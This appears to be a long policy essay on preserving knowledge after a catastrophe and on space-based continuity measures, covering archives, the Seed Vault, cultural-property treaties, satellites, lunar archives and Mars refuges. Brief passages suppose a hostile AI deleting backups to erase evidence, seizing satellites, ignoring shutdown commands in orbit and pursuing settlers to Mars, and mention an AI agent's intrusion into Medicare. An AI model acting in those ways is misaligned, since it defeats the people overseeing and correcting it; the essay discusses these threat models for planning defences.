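A knowledge preservation committee would try to preserve the written knowledge that people would need after a catastrophe lasting years. Fallback plans for a 72-hour outage assume that staff remember how to do their jobs and can look up whatever they have forgotten. But after a catastrophe that long, experienced engineers could be dead or scattered, their manuals could be on servers that nobody can reach, and people who had left routine decisions to AI might never have learned to make them.

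Its mandate could be short. The following is an illustration:

> The Knowledge Preservation Committee shall keep a list of the records people would need in order to recover from a catastrophe, arrange for independent custodians to hold copies, and test every two years whether people can find, read and use them. It shall not own any record, and shall open a sealed record only with the depositor's consent or on conditions the depositor accepted in advance.

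The committee would still have to decide what to keep, in what form and where, who may read it, who pays, and how to run the tests.

### What to keep

The strongest candidates for preservation are instructions for food, water, power and medicine that people can follow without AI or a network connection. They would cover how to save seed, how much chlorine makes water safe to drink, how to restart a power grid from a complete shutdown and how to produce basic antibiotics. The World Health Organization's list of essential medicines is a useful precedent for choosing which instructions to preserve. Since 1977 its experts have chosen the drugs that a health system needs most, and they now revise the list every two years.

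Some of this knowledge is local. Restarting a grid, for example, depends on which power stations can start without outside electricity. The committee should collect general manuals and leave local details to each country's fallback plan.

Written instructions also leave things out. In the 2000s the United States tried to resume production of Fogbank, a secret material in some of its nuclear warheads. The government had kept few records from the 1980s, and most of the people who had made the material had left. The government spent years and tens of millions of dollars recovering the process. Los Alamos scientists eventually found that an impurity in the old ingredients had been essential. Better records would have helped, but they would not have explained the impurity's role, because the original workers did not know about it.

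Libraries and museums already hold most of the world's scientific and cultural records, so the committee should look for gaps instead of copying everything. Cultural archives also have practical value because they contain land registers, court judgments and censuses, which survivors would need to settle who owns a field.

The archive should also cover AI itself. If people rebuilt large computers after an AI-caused disaster, they would want to know which systems had failed, what warnings the developers had seen and which safeguards had worked. Much of that evidence is in companies' private logs, which can be deleted or lost in a bankruptcy. OpenAI could trace its agent's intrusion into Medicare because it still had records of past runs. A convention could require developers to keep the records of any serious incident for 20 years, for example, and to deposit the final report in the archive.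 The archive should also include safety research that failed, because researchers seldom publish methods that did not work and others may waste years repeating them.

### The Hague committee and its list

States already have a committee that decides which cultural property deserves special treatment in war. The Hague Convention of 1954 obliges armies to spare important monuments, museums, libraries and archives. Its Second Protocol, adopted in 1999, created a list of property under "enhanced protection" and the committee that controls it.

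Under the protocol, whose text is in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Second Protocol to the Hague Convention of 1954* (2024), the committee has 12 member states. The parties elect them for four years and try to represent different regions and cultures. A member can be immediately re-elected once. Each member must send somebody qualified in heritage, defence or international law. The committee meets once a year and can also call emergency sessions. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, provides the secretariat and says this December's meeting lasts two days.

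A government can have a site or object listed only if the property is of the greatest importance for humanity, national law gives it the highest level of protection, and nobody may use it for military purposes. Other parties have 60 days to comment, and only on whether the property meets those conditions. The committee normally decides by two-thirds of the members voting, but it needs four-fifths if a party has submitted comments. If all 12 members vote, the first threshold is eight votes and the second is ten. Members cannot vote on property affected by a war in which they are fighting.

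These voting rules replaced a system under the 1954 convention in which a single state's objection could stop another state from registering property for "special protection". When Cambodia's government tried to register the temples of Angkor in 1972, Cuba, Egypt, Romania and Yugoslavia objected because they did not regard that government as legitimate. States registered only 18 sites in all. *How to protect outstanding cultural heritage from the ravages of war?* (Fobbe, 2025) blames the register's failure on this episode and on a rule that sites be far from military targets.

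The newer committee can act quickly. At an emergency session on 1 April 2026, it gave enhanced protection to 39 sites in Lebanon and released more than $100,000 (Geranpayeh, 2026, *Unesco grants enhanced protection to 39 Lebanese heritage sites as war escalates*). Armies must not attack listed property or use it to support military action, but the property loses this immunity if its use makes it a military target. People who break these rules can face prosecution.

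However, listing has not kept the property safe. Five castles in southern Lebanon had been on the list since November 2024, but ArtDependence's *Facing Major Threats, Six New Sites join UNESCO’s List of World Heritage* reports that they were suffering heavy damage by July 2026. Israel, one of the two sides in the war, has not joined the protocol, so the protocol's stricter rules do not bind Israeli forces.

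It is also unclear how much the system achieves elsewhere. *Evaluation of UNESCO's Standard-Setting Work of the Culture Sector* (McGuire, Koren and colleagues, 2018) could not establish whether more property would have been destroyed without the convention and its protocols. Few governments had sent in the reports they owed. Most surveyed officials who gave an opinion called the committee effective, but many interviewees complained that it had too little substantive discussion.

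A knowledge preservation committee could copy the voting rules and the bar on members with a stake in the decision. It could also help governments apply for enhanced protection for archive buildings, though a store of pump manuals might not count as cultural heritage of the greatest importance. That status would give an archive some protection from armies but not from cyberattacks or neglect.

### Whose knowledge goes in

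Choosing which records to recognise can be as political as choosing monuments. UNESCO's Memory of the World programme, which began in 1992, keeps a register of more than 500 important documents and collections. Registration brings recognition, but little money and no legal protection. Even so, Japan withheld its UNESCO contribution for part of 2016 after the programme registered Chinese documents on the Nanjing massacre. Since UNESCO changed the rules in 2021, a government can hold up a nomination by contesting it. The change reduces quarrels but lets a state keep evidence of its own crimes off the register.

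A recovery archive could avoid some of these disputes by giving each party a fixed allowance of perhaps 10,000 pages, whose contents no other party could veto. With 100 parties, that would be a million pages. Governments might still leave out minorities they dislike, so libraries, universities and communities should have their own allowance. The Hague protocol lets expert organisations recommend property to the committee, but the committee can then only invite the government concerned to apply.

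The number of languages the archive can cover depends partly on cost. If its core consists of 50 manuals of 100 pages each, translating it would cost $1 million per language at the $200 a page assumed earlier. The six official languages of the UN are the first languages of only about a third of the world's people. Adding thirty more would cost $30 million. Machine translation would cost far less, but a person would still have to check every drug dose. It would make sense to translate the water and medical manuals first, into as many languages as possible.

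Indigenous knowledge also raises the question of consent. The UN's 2007 declaration on the rights of Indigenous peoples recognises their right to control their traditional knowledge, including knowledge of seeds and medicines. This control matters in practice because companies have patented traditional remedies without asking or paying anyone. India responded to such patents by building a digital library of traditional medicine, which it opened to patent examiners but not to the general public.

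The committee should get consent from the people who hold the knowledge, not just from their government. It should ask separately about storing the knowledge, translating it and showing it to outsiders, because a community might agree to storage but refuse to let outsiders see it. The community should also be able to withdraw its consent later, which becomes difficult once its knowledge is on the same reel of film as thousands of other documents. Separate sealed containers would cost more but would let a community take its records back.

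### Paper, film or disk

Digital files are cheap to copy and easy to search, but people need electricity, a working computer and the right software to read them. In 1986 the BBC published a digital survey of British life on laser discs to mark 900 years since the Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of England, which scholars can still read on the original parchment. By about 2000 few machines could play the discs, and specialists had to write software that imitated the original computer.

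People can read paper without equipment, and microfilm with only light and a lens. Germany stores microfilm of its most important archives in steel barrels in a disused mine near Freiburg, where officials expect it to last at least 500 years. The mine is one of the few places that states registered for special protection under the 1954 convention.

Paper is bulky. A core of 5,000 pages would fit in a few boxes, so the committee could print hundreds of sets for town libraries and hospitals, but millions of scientific papers would have to go on film or disk. The Arctic World Archive, a commercial store in a Norwegian mine, writes digital data onto photographic film. In 2020 the software company GitHub placed 21 terabytes of open-source code there, with a guide that people can read under magnification.

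A small AI model on a laptop could help survivors search a digital library. But they should be able to find the right page without it, because the laptop will eventually fail and because they would need the page to check the model's answer.

### The arithmetic of copies

Suppose an archive has four copies of a record, and each has a 10% chance of being lost over some period. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all four is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01%. If there is also a 1% chance of a single event that destroys every copy, which engineers call a common-cause failure, the chance of losing everything rises to 1% plus 99% of 0.01%, or about 1.01%, which is about a hundred times higher.

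| Arrangement | Chance of losing every copy |
|---|---|
| Four copies, no shared event | 0.01% |
| Four copies, 1% shared event | 1.01% |
| Eight copies, same shared event | 1.00% |
| Four copies, one of them beyond the reach of the shared event | 0.11% |

Doubling the number of copies barely helps, because the shared event destroys the additional ones too. Moving one of the original four out of that event's reach cuts the risk by almost nine-tenths. The percentages are invented, and nobody has good figures for the loss of archives over centuries. But the conclusion holds whenever a shared event is much more likely than several separate losses happening together.

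An AI-caused disaster is more likely than a fire or flood to destroy several copies at once, because an AI system could deliberately target backups in different places. Criminals who attack hospitals routinely look for the backups first, and a capable AI system trying to erase evidence could do the same in many countries at once. It could not reach a copy on film in a mine with no network connection unless it recruited people to go there.

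Copies can also share less obvious weaknesses, such as the same software, encryption key, owner or source of money. The LOCKSS network, which began at Stanford University, lets libraries hold separate copies of journals and repair damaged files by comparing them. This protects better against a fire in one library than against a flaw in the software they all use. The Internet Archive, the largest public collection of old web pages, went offline for several days after an attack in October 2024. When US agencies removed health and climate data from their websites in early 2025, researchers could still use much of it because outside groups had copied it. Extra copies in the agencies' own data centres might not have helped, since the same officials would have controlled them all.

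The committee should also consider where archives are located. The Arctic World Archive is on Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago, a short drive from the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which stores duplicates of crop seeds. Both benefit from the cold and remoteness, but they depend on the same small town, airport and government. Survivors in Africa or South America might be unable to reach them. An archive with one site in each UN region would be easier to reach and less exposed to any one government. It would also provide most of the separation needed without anyone having to pay to put copies on the Moon or in orbit.

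The committee could require every essential record to be stored in at least three media and three regions, and by at least three custodians, one of which must not be a government. It should add identical copies only after a record meets this requirement, mainly so that more people have one nearby.

### Ownership and access at the Seed Vault

Governments that distrust each other have agreed to store valuable material in the same place, the Seed Vault. Norway built it inside a frozen mountain and opened it in 2008. It held 1,401,285 seed samples in June 2026, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026). NordGen, the Nordic genebank that operates the vault, counted 131 depositors at the end of 2025. Most are genebanks, which keep seeds for breeders and researchers. North and South Korea are both represented.

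Norway owns the building, but each depositor still owns its seeds. The staff do not open the sealed boxes, and only the depositor can take them back. A breeder who wants a sample has to ask the genebank that sent it. Depositors are also responsible for checking whether their seeds are still alive and for replacing old ones.

A treaty made these terms easier to accept. Governments had argued for years over who could use seeds collected in other countries. The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, which took effect in 2004, settled much of this by giving breeders access to many major crops on standard terms. Norway then went ahead with the Vault. Depositors agree to supply samples of treaty crops from their own collections. Norway's agriculture ministry runs the Vault, which is not a treaty body, with NordGen and the Crop Trust, an international fund for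 crop diversity. According to NordGen's *The Seed Vault opened for its 70th seed deposit*, a treaty fund helped new institutions take part in June 2026.

An AI-risk convention could divide the work in the same way. The parties would agree on rules for access, and existing archives would store the records under contract. Sealed boxes would suit company records and national plans, as well as Indigenous knowledge if the community itself deposited it. In February 2026 the Vault received traditional crops from Indigenous farmers in Guatemala, according to Polar Journal. When a national genebank deposits such seeds, it holds the right to withdraw them unless it has agreed otherwise with the farmers.

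Anyone should be able to read the practical manuals at the core of the archive at any time, because survivors cannot ask permission from a ministry that no longer exists. Other material can stay in sealed boxes, but each depositor should name successors who can open its boxes if the depositor ceases to exist.

### Dangerous knowledge

Some records could help people cause another catastrophe. A complete history of AI would include the weights of the most capable models (the numbers a model learns in training) and the methods used to train them. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model, and can often remove its safeguards with a little further training. An archive of training methods could also breach the research restrictions in a treaty such as the one Scher and colleagues propose.

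At least part of this material is worth preserving. Investigators may need a model's weights to find out why it caused an incident. Safety researchers cannot check old findings without knowing how developers trained the systems. Biologists have faced a similar conflict. In December 2011, US government advisers recommended that two journals leave out details of how scientists had made bird flu spread more easily between mammals. Officials tried to set up a way to send the details only to researchers who needed them, but could not do so in time. The advisers changed their minds after seeing revised papers, and both journals published them in 2012.

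Sealed access, the arrangement those officials were looking for, keeps the material locked in the archive and opens it only to approved people or after a defined event. This avoids having to destroy anything. But someone must decide who qualifies, and after a catastrophe that person may be dead or may answer to whoever has seized power. A single vault of dangerous material is also an obvious target, and staff with access could copy the material.

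Divided custody reduces the danger from any one thief or official. The archive encrypts the file and splits the key between several custodians, so that a minimum number of them must cooperate to open it. This also increases the risk that nobody can open it. Suppose the encrypted file survives, and each of five custodians has an independent 10% chance of losing their share of the key and a 10% chance of letting it leak.

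| Arrangement | Chance that the contents are lost | Chance that they leak |
|---|---|---|
| Five complete, readable copies | 0.001% | 41% |
| A divided key that any three custodians can use | 0.86% | 0.86% |

For dangerous material, this looks like a good trade-off. But the figures hold only if custodians fail independently, and a war could cut off three at once. Requiring all five shares would be worse, because losing one would make the material unrecoverable. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members are experts in cryptography, had to repeat an election in 2025 because the system needed all three trustees' parts of the key and one trustee lost his.

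Excluding dangerous material is the simplest option, since nobody can steal from an archive what it does not contain. The case against it is that companies and governments will keep their own copies, so exclusion may deprive only independent researchers. It is also irreversible if the other copies later disappear, and officials could label embarrassing evidence as dangerous to keep it out. Excluding a single file may achieve little when a reader can reconstruct it from several harmless ones.

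The archive should probably exclude the weights of the most capable models and full training methods. Survivors without large data centres could not run such a model, so archiving it would help them very little, while a thief with the right computers could use it immediately. Divided custody would suit the weights of a model that is evidence in an investigation, until the investigation ends. Technical details of incidents could be sealed, with a date for reviewing the restriction. Small models that anyone can already download need no protection. A panel separate from the developers and their home governments should make these decisions and publish its reasons, even when it cannot publish the material.

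### Who pays

The Hague committee shows how little a voluntary fund may raise. McGuire and colleagues report that by 2018, four countries had given a total of about $238,000 specifically for the convention and its protocols, with Sweden giving the most and Georgia just $1,000.

Small grants can still be useful. UNESCO's *Report on the implementation of international assistance* (2022) describes how Mexico used $44,400 to prepare a risk plan for its National Museum of Anthropology, which it finished within two years. In 2020 the committee granted Barbados $46,000 to digitise and conserve documents from the period of slavery. Volcanic ash, a hurricane and the pandemic delayed the work, and two years later the government and UNESCO had still not signed the contract. After Ukraine asked for emergency help in March 2022, the committee approved $50,000. The war made the transfer difficult, and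 other donors had covered the planned work by the time UNESCO proposed spending the money on protective supplies instead. For an archive, this is a reason to fund it before an emergency.

The Seed Vault has a firmer financial basis because one rich government, Norway's, paid to build it and depositors store their seeds free of charge. This arrangement makes it easy for poor countries to join but leaves the vault dependent on Norway's goodwill. An endowment for the archive would spread the cost among the treaty's parties. If the archive needed $1 million a year and could safely spend 4% of its capital annually, it would need $25 million, or $250,000 from each of 100 parties.

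No endowment will pay for electricity after a financial collapse, so essential records should be kept where they can survive for decades without heating, cooling or paid staff. Even the Vault does not fully meet this standard. In October 2016, meltwater and rain entered its access tunnel and froze. The seeds were unharmed, but Norway had to rebuild the tunnel.

### Testing recovery

The war in Syria was the Vault's first real test. The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) had a genebank near Aleppo with one of the world's most important collections of wheat, barley, lentils and chickpeas. Between 2008 and 2014 it sent 116,476 samples to Svalbard, or 80% of the collection it held in trust, according to ICARDA. By 2015 the seeds in Aleppo were still safe in storage, but ICARDA's scientists could no longer grow new seed from them or send any to breeders.

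ICARDA withdrew 38,071 samples from the Vault in 2015, 54,356 in 2017 and the last 24,049 in 2019. It planted them in Lebanon and Morocco, where it set up new genebanks. The seeds from the first two withdrawals germinated well, according to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished*. By October 2019 ICARDA had sent 71,229 new samples back to Svalbard, 61% of the number it had withdrawn. The Crop Trust reported in *More Than 50,000 Seeds Withdrawn From Seed Vault* that it had spent just over $75,000 on the shipments by 2017.

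The test succeeded, but under fairly favorable conditions. ICARDA's scientists had survived and knew how to grow each crop, planes were flying, Lebanon and Morocco had land and laboratories, and donors could pay. Even then, the withdrawals alone took four years. Nobody has tested whether people could use an archive without any of those advantages, as they might have to after a global catastrophe.

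The committee could cheaply test whether some of the preserved records can be retrieved and used. Every two years it could choose 20 records at random, ask each custodian to produce them, and time the retrieval. It could then give some of the manuals to people who had never done the task, in a place without internet or AI, and ask them to disinfect a tank of water or repair a hand pump. Engineers and doctors would supervise, judge the results, and check the more dangerous procedures without attempting them on patients. If a team failed, the manual would be rewritten and a new team would try again. The Vault has run a comparable experiment on seeds since 2020, in which scientists will test stored samples every ten years for a century.

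## A space-based continuity committee

ICARDA's scientists could arrange their seed shipments by phone and email, but people might have to do such work by satellite if an AI-caused emergency took down networks on the ground. A space-based continuity committee would start with this problem. It could also consider storing archives off Earth and supporting space settlements that might outlast a catastrophe on Earth, but these projects are much less developed and far more expensive for what they would achieve.

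| Task | What exists in 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping satellite services working | Four global navigation systems, several commercial communication networks, and more than 270 satellites available for mapping disasters | Shared software, ground stations and owners |
| Storing archives off Earth | A few small private archives | Survivors could not fetch them |
| Supporting settlements | Two crewed space stations, which depend on supplies from Earth | Nobody has built a self-sufficient habitat, even on Earth |

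### Satellites in an AI emergency

Satellites carry calls and data, photograph damage and broadcast the signals that phones use to find their position. Those signals also carry very accurate time, which phone networks and some power grids use to synchronise their equipment. Losing the signals would therefore affect people who rely on those networks, even if they don't use satellite navigation.

An attack or a software fault can disrupt these services while the satellites keep working. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers broke into the ground network behind Viasat's satellite internet service and disabled tens of thousands of customers' modems. About 5,800 wind turbines in Germany lost their remote connection. In July 2025, a software fault in Starlink's core network cut off users around the world for about two and a half hours, although thousands of its satellites were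 in good order.

A large number of satellites gives less protection than it seems to when one event can disable them all. A hospital with two satellite terminals from one company could lose both to a single bad update. The committee could recommend that hospitals and grid operators use two networks with different owners and ground stations, and test both with the mains power off. Phone companies could also install clocks that stay accurate for several days without a satellite signal.

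### Bodies that already do some of the work

Five existing arrangements cover parts of this task.

| Body | Members | How it decides | What triggers action | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) | 110 states | Consensus | Scheduled meetings only | Negotiated the main space treaties; no agreed report in June 2026 |
| International Charter Space and Major Disasters | 17 institutions, mostly space agencies | Each member helps voluntarily | A request from an authorised user | At least 859 disasters |
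| Tampere Convention | 49 states in 2018 | Each state may request, offer or refuse help | A request for telecommunications help | In force since 2005; little sign of formal use |
| International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) | 81 observatories, institutions and astronomers | A steering committee issues warnings | A 1% chance of impact | One asteroid |
| Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) | 20, mostly space agencies | Consensus, except when electing a chair | A 1% chance within 50 years, from an asteroid wider than 50 metres | Considered the same asteroid and judged it too early to act |

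The disasters Charter could help soonest. The European and French space agencies proposed it in 1999, and according to CNES's *Charte Internationale « Espace et Catastrophes Majeures »*, it has helped more than 134 countries. International Charter Space and Major Disasters' *Charter Activation Process* describes a procedure that requires no committee meeting or vote. A disaster agency calls a 24-hour operator, who checks the caller's identity and request form. An on-call officer then chooses the satellites that can take useful pictures soonest, and their owners point them at the disaster if they can. Specialists turn the pictures into maps, which a project manager sends to the disaster agency.

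The procedure is used regularly. The UN's satellite centre, UNOSAT, made 22 of the requests in 2024, about 26% of the total, according to the International Charter Space and Major Disasters' *Global Reach*. That implies roughly 85 requests that year.

The Charter covers natural disasters and technological accidents. That probably includes a chemical plant explosion caused by an AI system but not a payments system failure, which satellite images wouldn't help with. Images taken at night could show which districts had lost electricity after an attack on the grid, but members might disagree about whether a deliberate attack counts as an accident.

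An AI-risk convention could settle that question in an agreement with the Charter's members, without buying satellites. The Canadian Space Agency's *A Global Response to Disasters* (2025) describes existing agreements that let two UN bodies and an Asian network, Sentinel Asia, make requests on behalf of their users. A similar agreement could let the convention's duty office ask for images when a country's disaster agency is offline.

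The Tampere Convention helps relief teams get satellite phones through customs. States adopted it in 1998 after finding that teams often waited for import permits and radio licences. Parties waive such requirements during a disaster, and a state that accepts help keeps control of it on its own territory. A state can request help from another party directly or through the UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator. The treaty defines disasters to include serious disruption caused by human activity, so it would cover many AI emergencies.

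Logistics Cluster's *Information and Communication Technology (ICT)* notes that these duties bind only states that have ratified the treaty. *Tampere Convention*, from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, gives no example of a state formally using the treaty. Even so, parties to an AI-risk convention could join the Tampere Convention or apply the same waivers among themselves. Either would be quicker than having a committee draft new rules.

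### The asteroid alert of 2025

The two asteroid groups offer a useful model for warnings. Astronomers using a telescope in Chile first reported the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and observatories around the world began to track it. Three centres separately calculated the chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting* (2025) records that IAWN prepared a warning only after all three agreed that the chance exceeded 1%.

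On 29 January 2025, the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) sent the warning to every UN member. The chance of impact was then 1.3%, and it rose to 3.1% before further observations reduced it, according to Kofler's *Near Earth Asteroids*. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) ended the warning on 24 February, when the chance was 0.004%.

SMPAG, which would plan a mission to deflect an asteroid, discussed the case in early February and decided it was too soon to act. Its members had met weekly since August 2024 to practise on an invented asteroid, so they already knew the procedure. Under the terms of reference in SMPAG (2019), members pay their own costs and accept no legal obligations. A member that disagrees with a decision can have its written opinion recorded. The chair rotates, so UNOOSA acts as permanent secretariat to keep the records and provide continuity.

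A resilience committee could copy the main steps of the asteroid warning process by agreeing on a threshold in advance, having separate teams check the evidence and warning every party at the same time. Asteroids are an easier case, though, because anyone with a good telescope can check an orbit and no government has a motive to hide one. The warning also came 33 days after the first sighting, which was soon enough for a possible impact almost eight years away but would be too late for an attack on a power grid.

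### What COPUOS could contribute

COPUOS, founded in 1958, has one subcommittee for scientific and technical questions and another for law. It would be the natural place to negotiate new space rules, but it is working badly. Martinez (2026) reports in *COPUOS at a turning point* that in June 2026 its members could not agree on a report of their session, so they had no agreed agenda for 2027. They had argued over the term "developing countries", which the United States wanted to replace. The UN's shortage of cash had cut the session from eight days to seven, and some documents reached delegates only on the last afternoon.

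One of its expert groups studies how satellite operators share contact details and check for possible collisions. If an AI system seized control of satellites, or their owners lost contact with them, other operators would need to know whom to call and which satellites to move. The group failed to agree on its draft recommendations in June. An AI-risk convention could help by paying for meetings and supplying scenarios, which would be more useful than starting a rival group.

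The countries that run satellite navigation systems already meet in the International Committee on Global Navigation Satellite Systems to discuss how to make those systems work together. That committee could take on the question of backup time signals. The continuity committee would then spend much of its time writing agreements and checking that they worked.

### Archives on the Moon

An archive copy stored on the Moon would be safe from fires and wars on Earth, and from most cyberattacks. The Arch Mission Foundation, an American nonprofit, has tried several times to put one there. Its first lunar library held about 30 million pages on thin nickel discs and travelled on an Israeli lander, Beresheet, which crashed in April 2019. The foundation lost another copy in January 2024, when the Peregrine lander failed to reach the Moon. A month later, a further copy reached the Moon on the lander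 Odysseus, which tipped over.

Discs of this kind need no power, so they could last a very long time, but nobody can read them without going to the Moon. A society that can do that is unlikely to need instructions for disinfecting water. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger proposed a lunar archive in 2018 for a different reader, a civilisation that might arise on Earth millions of years after humans died out. They wanted the archive to explain how humanity had ended. This aim is coherent, but it has little to do with recovery.

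An archive that broadcast its contents by radio would be more useful to survivors. But it would need power and working electronics for decades, and if it accepted commands from Earth, an attacker could send them too. In 2025 the company Lonestar sent a small working data store to the Moon, but its lander fell on its side and ran out of power within about a day. An archive could eventually use LunaNet, a lunar communication network that space agencies are planning and that would not depend on the internet on Earth. A committee led by IOAG, a group that coordinates agencies' communication systems, is responsible for recommending how to govern the network.

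Astrobotic, which built Peregrine, has advertised delivery to the Moon's surface at $1.2 million per kilogram. A few discs would be affordable at that price, but $1.2 million would also print 4,800 sets of the 5,000-page core archive at five cents a page, and people could read those where they live.

### How the Outer Space Treaty would apply

If the parties to an AI-risk convention hired an American company to bury an archive on the Moon, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 would apply in several ways. At least 116 states have ratified the treaty, according to NTI's *Outer Space Treaty*. The text is in UNOOSA's *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*.

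Article II bars states from claiming any part of the Moon, so the parties could own the archive but not the ground around it. Under Article VIII, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction over it. A conference of the parties probably couldn't register the archive, so it would have to choose a government that the other parties trusted to register it.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorise and supervise it. That supervision can fail, as it did when the Arch Mission Foundation added thousands of dried tardigrades, which are hardy microscopic animals, to the Beresheet archive without telling the organisation that ran the mission. Article IX obliges states to avoid harmful contamination, but a government can hardly enforce that if it doesn't know what is on board.

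Article IX also requires a government to consult others before any activity that it has reason to believe would cause "potentially harmful interference" with their activities. The treaty doesn't define the phrase, but a landing close to the archive might qualify, since rocket exhaust can throw moon dust a long way. In October 2025, SMPAG asked its lawyers what the phrase meant, because several spacecraft may visit the asteroid Apophis when it passes Earth in 2029 (*Summary of the 25th Meeting*, 2025). The Artemis Accords, a set of American-led principles, provide for safety zones around lunar sites. By January 2026, 61 countries had joined them (*Oman signed the Artemis Accords*, 2026), but China and Russia had not.

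Two further articles make it hard to keep secrets on the Moon. States must tell the UN and the public, as far as is practicable, what they are doing there and where. They must also open their installations to other parties' representatives on a reciprocal basis, after reasonable notice. This openness would help future readers find the archive, but it would also make the location available to any hostile AI system. A sealed store of dangerous material should therefore stay on Earth.

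People in a settlement would remain under the jurisdiction of the state that had registered their base. The treaty has no rule for what happens if that state ceases to exist, which is the situation a refuge is supposed to survive.

### The argument for a refuge

The basic argument for a refuge is that living on several planets might save a species from a disaster that would wipe it out on one. In 2015 Seth Baum, David Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra argued that the best refuge would need nothing from the Earth's surface, including sunlight, and that people could build one underground, underwater or in space. Nick Beckstead was more doubtful in a paper the same year. He thought refuges would save humanity in few catastrophes, because in most either enough people would survive elsewhere or the people in the refuge would die too.

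Michael Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, applies the argument to AI in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024). Nobody has detected another civilisation, and one explanation is a "great filter", an obstacle that few or no civilisations get past. Garrett suggests that the obstacle is superintelligent AI, which civilisations may develop within decades, well before they can live on more than one planet. If people lived on several planets, those on one could survive an AI disaster on another and learn from it.

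He supports this with the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in the galaxy are sending out radio signals at a given time. Garrett sets the astronomical factors at about 0.1 a year. He takes an optimistic figure of 0.1 for the chance that a suitable planet produces a technical civilisation. Multiplying the two by a civilisation's lifetime in years, L, gives:

N ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01L

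If AI ends most civilisations after 100 to 200 years, N is only one or two, so silence is what astronomers should expect.

But the second figure is little more than a guess, and Garrett notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. If the chance were one in a million, civilisations that lasted a million years would still give an N of only 0.1. The galaxy would then be silent even without AI disasters, so the silence is weak evidence that AI destroys civilisations.

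It is also unclear why the machines would be silent. Garrett thinks a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to space travel, so an AI system that destroyed its makers might spread and become visible, though he suggests it could also perish with them. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that a civilisation with autonomous industry could send out probes, archives or "seed systems" so quietly that nobody would notice.

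None of this refutes the case for a refuge, which does not depend on aliens. Its difficulties are practical.

### Supplies, cost and time

Crews on the International Space Station recycle about 98% of their water, but their food, medicines and spare parts come from Earth. Good opportunities to launch to Mars come about every 26 months, and a settlement there that relied on deliveries might last only a few years after a catastrophe on Earth ended them. Closed habitats are hard to run even on Earth. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a large greenhouse complex in Arizona. The oxygen level fell from about 21% to 14%, and the operators had to pump in more.

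Estimates of the number of settlers needed vary widely. In 2020 the engineer Jean-Marc Salotti compared the hours of work needed for survival on Mars with the hours available, and calculated that 110 people might be enough to survive. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX wants to settle Mars, has said a self-sustaining city would need about a million. The difference depends largely on how much of modern industry the settlers would have to reproduce. Most of the million would make things, such as computer chips, that a settlement of 110 would have to do without.

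The cost would far exceed a treaty committee's budget. NASA spends roughly $3 billion a year on the space station, which usually holds seven people and is only about 400 kilometres above Earth. That is about 5,000 times the yearly cost of the 15-member committee in the earlier example.

The worst problem may be how long a settlement would take to build. Garrett thinks that a self-sustaining one could take many decades or even centuries, and Musk suggested 40 to 100 years from the first flight. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each year carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe that only such a settlement could survive. If the settlement takes 60 years to build, there is a 45% chance that the catastrophe comes first. The chance is higher if the danger from AI is greatest in the next two decades. The robotic programme that would normally prepare the way is also behind. MEPAG (2026), a group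 that advises NASA on Mars, found that the agency's planned activities did not match its own long-term plan.

### Whether distance would help

Musk once told Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, that people should settle Mars to have somewhere to go if AI turned against them. Hassabis replied that the AI would follow them, according to a 2017 article in *Vanity Fair*.

Hassabis's reply is convincing if a superintelligence were trying to kill everyone. Malicious software could reach Mars by radio in three to 22 minutes. The settlers would probably depend on AI to run their air and water systems, which would make them easier to attack than farmers on Earth. Cutting the radio link would help for a while, but a system that controlled Earth's industry could travel to Mars by spacecraft and would withstand the journey better than people do.

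Distance protects people much better against dangers that don't involve deliberate pursuit. If somebody used AI to design a pathogen, the flight to Mars would take six months or more and act as a quarantine. A nuclear war on Earth would not hurt people on Mars directly. But remote islands offer some of the same protection. In 2020, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson ranked island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics. Australia, New Zealand and Iceland, which already have farms, hospitals and breathable air, came out best.

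A space refuge therefore seems most useful against catastrophes that make the whole surface of the Earth uninhabitable but leave no hostile intelligence behind. AI might cause a few of these, but they are a small part of the risk that the convention would address, and underground refuges would protect people from some of them sooner.

### Computing in orbit

Companies may put powerful AI systems in space long before anyone settles there. China launched the first 12 satellites of a computing network in May 2025. The American company Starcloud launched a satellite with an advanced Nvidia chip that November, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to operate up to a million satellites as data centres. Data centres in orbit can draw power from almost constant sunlight and avoid local objections to new buildings.

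For an AI-risk convention, this would create a gap in inspection. The right to visit installations applies on the Moon and other celestial bodies but not in orbit. Inspectors could not easily reach a satellite anyway, and officials could not unplug it, so they would have to rely on a shutdown command, which an out-of-control system might ignore. A developer could also try to register its satellites in a country outside the convention. Using outposts in space as test beds for AI, as Garrett suggests, would make all this harder, because an AI system with a radio link is not really isolated.

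Electrical power still limits the danger. The International Space Station's solar panels supply roughly 100 kilowatts on average, so a 100-megawatt data centre would need about a thousand times as much. Astronomers and governments would notice anything that large, and launches are difficult to hide. Many small linked satellites would be harder to judge, because an observer could estimate their power from their solar panels but couldn't tell what they were computing.

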